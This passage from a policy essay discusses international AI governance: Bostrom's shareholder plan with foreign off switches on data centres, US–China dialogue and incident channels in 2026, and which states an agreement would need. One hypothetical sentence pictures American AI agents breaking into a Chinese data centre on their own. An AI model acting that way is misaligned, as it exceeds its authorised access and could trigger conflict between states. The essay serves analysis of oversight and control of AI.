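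The government of the company's home country could set safety standards and stop dangerous products. In return, it would promise not to nationalize the company, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. To make this promise believable, the company could place some of its data centres abroad. It could also give other countries a way to switch off those in the United States. For instance, if 12 countries held keys and the computers ran only while at least five kept sending approval, any eight could stop them by withholding it.

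A foreign off switch would protect shareholders, but an American president would probably reject it once the armed forces depended on the company's models. The promise not to seize the company looks less reliable after the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February 2026. Spreading data centres across countries would also give thieves more places to steal the model from.

Bostrom argues that his plan is fairer than an American government project, which would exclude the rest of the world. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). He puts global share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92, and a project owned equally by all Americans at 0.96. These figures support his comparison, but both are close to the maximum. Someone with no savings in a poor country would gain little from the right to buy shares, although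 a government, pension fund or charity could buy shares for them.

Bostrom accepts that foreign investment is not enough at present to make rival states abandon their own projects, and hopes only that it would make those projects less urgent. A single American company could also pause without worrying about domestic competitors. To create one, however, the government might have to waive antitrust law so that the company could buy its competitors.

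Owning shares does not necessarily make anyone more careful. Investors in Beijing and Boston would both have reason to protect the company, but also to want its next product soon. The plan therefore addresses fear of a rival's victory better than it addresses misalignment, MIRI's main concern.

### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

Talks between the US and Chinese governments have moved far more slowly than AI development. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), the two governments recognised the need for formal talks in November 2023 and met in Geneva six months later, with modest results. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the delegations, in which the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political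 and foreign policy officials.

The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of American government, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Before the 2026 summits, the only concrete understanding on AI between the United States and China was the one Biden and Xi reached in November 2024 about human control of nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without a dialogue.

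Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the first meeting of the new dialogue took place shortly before Xi's state visit to the United States in September. After the visit, both governments announced that they would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

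The two texts use different names for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general. But the Chinese version, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes next to the American one, still calls it AI. A treaty that restricted "superintelligence" would need a much clearer definition.

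If American AI agents broke into a Chinese data centre on their own, the US government could use the incident channel to explain quickly that it had not ordered an attack. But Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel might prevent an accidental war, but it gives neither country a reason to train its models more slowly.

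Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control. The account records no agreement on AI and does not mention military AI.

The next day the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He called this very important (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). But Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, and neither side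 has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

| Subject | Where it was recorded | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments' texts, September | Who attends and what the talks should produce |
| Incident channel | Both governments' texts, September | Which incidents count and what notice is due |
| AI under human control | China's account of Xi's remarks, November | What control requires |
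| People involved in military decisions | Bessent's spoken remarks, November | Which decisions, and how anyone would check |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Press reports, November | What the guardrails are |

The source for the last row is BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a financial news page and a weak source for diplomatic wording. The same article says the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who saw the new restrictions as a test of the improved relations. The restrictions could also make verification harder in the long run, because they give China a stronger reason to make its own chips, which American inspectors would find harder to count.

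By early December, the two governments had put nothing in writing that limited AI development. Tomasik had hoped that governments would start thinking about AI decades before it became powerful, when they could wait for negotiations without falling far behind, but they began after their companies had already built it.

### How few states would be enough

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of today's leading labs, but Daley acknowledges that a working system would also need the participation of other states that host chips, cloud services or parts of a training run. Some of these states would make enforcement easier. The most advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan that depend on Dutch machines, so a few allies could help track nearly all of the supply.

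The Gulf states complicate the idea of an agreement among a few states. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Emirati and Qatari state-backed funds have also invested in leading American labs. A minority shareholder cannot order a lab to continue training, but a government with large data centres on its territory can decide whether to admit inspectors. It might also host developers who wanted to escape a treaty.

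Open-weight models reach many more countries. Roytburg describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. Once a company has published a model's weights, no government can recall every copy. A ban on larger training runs would still slow progress at the frontier, but it would not take away models that people already had. Brookings lists open-source models among the issues the American–Chinese dialogue has to settle.

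The number of states that matter to an agreement will probably grow. If the computing power needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. A thousand H100s could then train it in a month, and many countries could afford those. Two governments may be enough to begin an agreement, but they would have to bring in others before the necessary equipment became common.

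Vaynman and Volpe doubt that an agreement between two states would be enough even now, because several states have advanced AI and companies are as important as governments. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, they propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would set standards and pressure outsiders. The cartel would try to keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for instance through separate hardware or hidden digital marks. This would make later arms control easier without slowing AI development in general.

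They give three reasons why companies might join. Some customers pay more for certified products, as they do for wood from well-managed forests. Companies also fear exclusion from regulated markets. American chemical firms supported the treaty against chemical weapons partly because being outside it could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments can also provide services that companies lack, such as the customs checks used to keep out diamonds that finance wars. These are better reasons to expect cooperation than goodwill alone, and they depend on governments acting as customers and regulators.

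The cartel would still fail if cheating gave a country a large enough advantage. Vaynman and Volpe write that their plan works only if any secret lead is short and brings limited benefits, and if the first country to reach AGI does not gain the power to eliminate its rivals. If an intelligence explosion could give one country that power, a cartel would break down when it was most needed.
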